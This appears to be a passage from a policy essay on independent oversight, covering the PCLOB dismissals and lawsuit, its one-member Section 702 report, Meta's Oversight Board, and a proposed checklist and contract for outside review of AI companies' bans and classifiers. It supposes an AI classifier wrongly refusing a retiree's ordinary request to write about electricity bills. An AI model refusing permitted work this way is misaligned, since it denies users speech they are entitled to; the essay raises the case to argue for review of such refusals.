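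Both 3–2 votes followed party lines, so the president's choice of members affects what the board recommends. But the dissenters published their reasons, so Congress could read both sides before deciding. Few other people with access to the classified evidence could disagree in public.

### The removals and the lawsuit

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two of the board's Democrats, and told them to resign within two days or lose their positions. They refused, and the White House dismissed them. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the Democrat who chaired the board, was already due to leave. That left one member, Beth Williams, who had voted against the 2023 report.

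With fewer than three members, the board could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Earlier, the rebuilt board could not function until the Senate confirmed enough members in August 2012, and it again lacked a quorum from early 2017 to October 2018.

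LeBlanc and Felten sued. The case went to Judge Walton, who had restricted the phone records searches in 2009. In May 2025 Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful, reasoning that they would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee." A federal appeals court suspended the ruling on July 1. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the appeals judges reasoned that senior officials generally serve at the president's pleasure unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and they thought this statute probably did not.

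Congress had contributed to the problem in 2007, when it removed the board from White House control without specifying when a president could dismiss a member. But an explicit rule might not have helped. The law creating the Federal Trade Commission listed permissible reasons for dismissal, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could fire a commissioner anyway. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that the decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent.

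The appeals court had put LeBlanc and Felten's case on hold to wait for that decision. It apparently had not ruled by mid-November, when James (2026) urged it to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. LeBlanc and Felten can argue that the board mainly advises and informs, whereas the Federal Trade Commission enforces laws. But that argument would be weaker for a watchdog with power to stop an agency's work. In the American system, that power is safer with a court, since a president can't fire a judge.

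Whichever side wins, the delay has already left the board without a quorum. Felten's term expired in January 2025, and the limit of one more year to await a successor ran out while the case was on hold. If LeBlanc returned to join Williams, the board would still be one member short. Letting members stay on after their terms expire helps a board keep working when appointments are slow, but it doesn't protect the board from dismissals.

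In February 2025 the Brennan Center (2025) and other groups warned Congress that weakening the board could also endanger an agreement that companies use to transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States. European officials had treated the board's oversight as one of the agreement's safeguards.

### A report from a board of one

In April 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, the board published a staff report on the program. It praised the program's intelligence value and found that compliance had improved. It also warned that the FBI might be making too few searches for Americans and missing threats as a result.

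Critics dismissed the report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* quotes Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology calling it a "BethCLOB report," a play on the board's initials and Williams's first name. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns had produced it. Wyden objected that the board's only remaining member was "a former Trump appointee."

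The board replied that its professional staff had produced the report under rules for working without a quorum. A full board had adopted those rules in October 2024, so Williams had not created them for this report. The Volokh Conspiracy called the report a "fount of information" about how the 2024 reforms were working. For example, the report explained the FBI's search filter and described disputes over how much of the surveillance court's work members of Congress could see. It also stated that almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained information from Section 702.

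The factual findings deserve more weight than the critics gave them, especially on compliance, where the Justice Department's inspector general had reached a similar conclusion. The missing members matter for the warning about too few searches, because that warning is a judgment about how to balance security against privacy. In 2023 three members thought the searches needed a judge's approval and two disagreed, but in 2026 no one was left to write an opposing opinion.

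A duty to publish is much weaker if the organization under review controls the release. The legal deadline has passed, but the government still has not released the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling, which might help readers judge the report. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center requested the ruling in October. The intelligence director's office agreed to process the request quickly and then stopped answering, so the group sued on November 24.

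### Meta's Oversight Board

AI companies do not answer to any of these institutions for the accounts they ban or the requests their models refuse. The closest corporate precedent is the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases about Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for it and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Meta cannot take back money it has given to the trust, but it can decide not to add more.

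When the Board rules on a post, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also consider the Board's policy recommendations and respond publicly, but it may reject them. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to remove a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

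By the Board's own count, Meta has nevertheless carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations, a respectable record for advice it was free to ignore. But the figure combines finished work with partial measures and promises, and a clearer sentence in a policy counts as much as a major reform. Because Meta refused to publish error rates after the Colombian cartoon case, outsiders also cannot check whether its promised changes worked.

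The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021, while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, it asked how the company treated prominent users. Facebook did not fully explain "cross-check," a system it used to give millions of accounts extra review before removing their posts. The Board learned the system's scale from journalists with leaked documents, and later wrote that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming."

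Meta's Oversight Board could not have stopped the company from ending its American fact-checking program and loosening its speech rules in January 2025, even if the Board had been well informed. That April, the Board criticized Meta for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights. People can reasonably disagree about whether the new rules were better, but the Board could not delay them while it investigated.

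### What AI companies accept now

Outside review of AI companies' speech decisions is much weaker than Meta's arrangement. Reviews like those Anthropic has requested, or the Oversight Board's tests of chatbots, can reveal biased answers, but the reviewers don't see which accounts a company investigated or which users its classifiers flagged.

No leading AI company appears to let an outside body reverse a ban or suspend a classifier because it treats one opinion worse than another. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a model's release, but its members all sit on the company's own board, and it deals with dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon would not reveal why it refused to write about electricity bills for the Ohio retiree.

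Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Global Network Initiative, an association of companies, human rights groups, investors and academics. Independent assessors periodically examine how its member companies respond to government demands that affect free expression or privacy, and they look at particular cases. The assessors' full reports are confidential, and companies share control of the association, but other AI companies could adopt the same kind of review. Assessors could then find out whether a company had logged an official's phone call about data centers.

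Congress could create a stronger body by law, but if that body could tell companies how their models should answer political questions, its members might impose the viewpoint control they were supposed to prevent. The Supreme Court warned against something similar in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), writing that the government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. A private reviewer that companies accept by contract would be safer. The reviewer could have power over searches, classifiers and bans, while the company would still decide the content of political answers.

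### A checklist for a proposed body

The table lists what an AI company should require of any oversight body. It also shows how well the Oversight Board would meet those requirements if an AI company hired it on the terms that Meta accepted.

| Question | Minimum standard | The Oversight Board on Meta's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Can it see the raw records? | It chooses samples from search logs and classifier decisions, including cases nobody appealed | Fails. It mostly sees appeals and whatever the company provides |
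| Are its members independent? | The company cannot choose or dismiss them after the first appointments | Mostly passes. Trustees formally appoint and remove members, though Meta helped choose the first ones |
| Can it halt a practice? | It can suspend a search or classifier for a limited time | Fails. Its orders cover particular posts, and identical ones where feasible |
| Does it have to publish? | It publishes by a fixed date without the company's approval | Partly passes. It publishes its decisions, but Meta has withheld figures |
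| Can it work with empty seats? | Someone other than the company fills vacancies, and a small panel can act | Passes. Panels of members decide most cases |
| Is its money secure? | The company pays for several years in advance | Partly passes. The trust is irrevocable, but Meta decides whether to renew it |

Suppose the company's classifier starts blocking the claim that data centers raise electricity bills. The retiree asks for ten comments, gets a refusal and gives up. The Board receives no appeal, so it doesn't know about the refusal. If a more persistent user appealed, the Board could order the company to restore that person's account. But it could only recommend that the company fix the classifier, which would keep blocking the claim for everyone else in the meantime.

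The company could fix this by changing the contract. Each month the Board's staff would choose 500 flagged requests at random, with names removed. If they found that the classifier was flagging an opinion, a panel of three could suspend the classifier for 14 days. The company could override the suspension only by publishing a signed explanation within 48 hours.

A suspension could help a real influence operation, especially just before an election. To limit that risk, bans based on other evidence would stay in force, and investigators could keep examining accounts that used fake personas. Some operators would probably still get through during those two weeks, and the company would have to accept that if it wanted the Board to be able to stop a practice.
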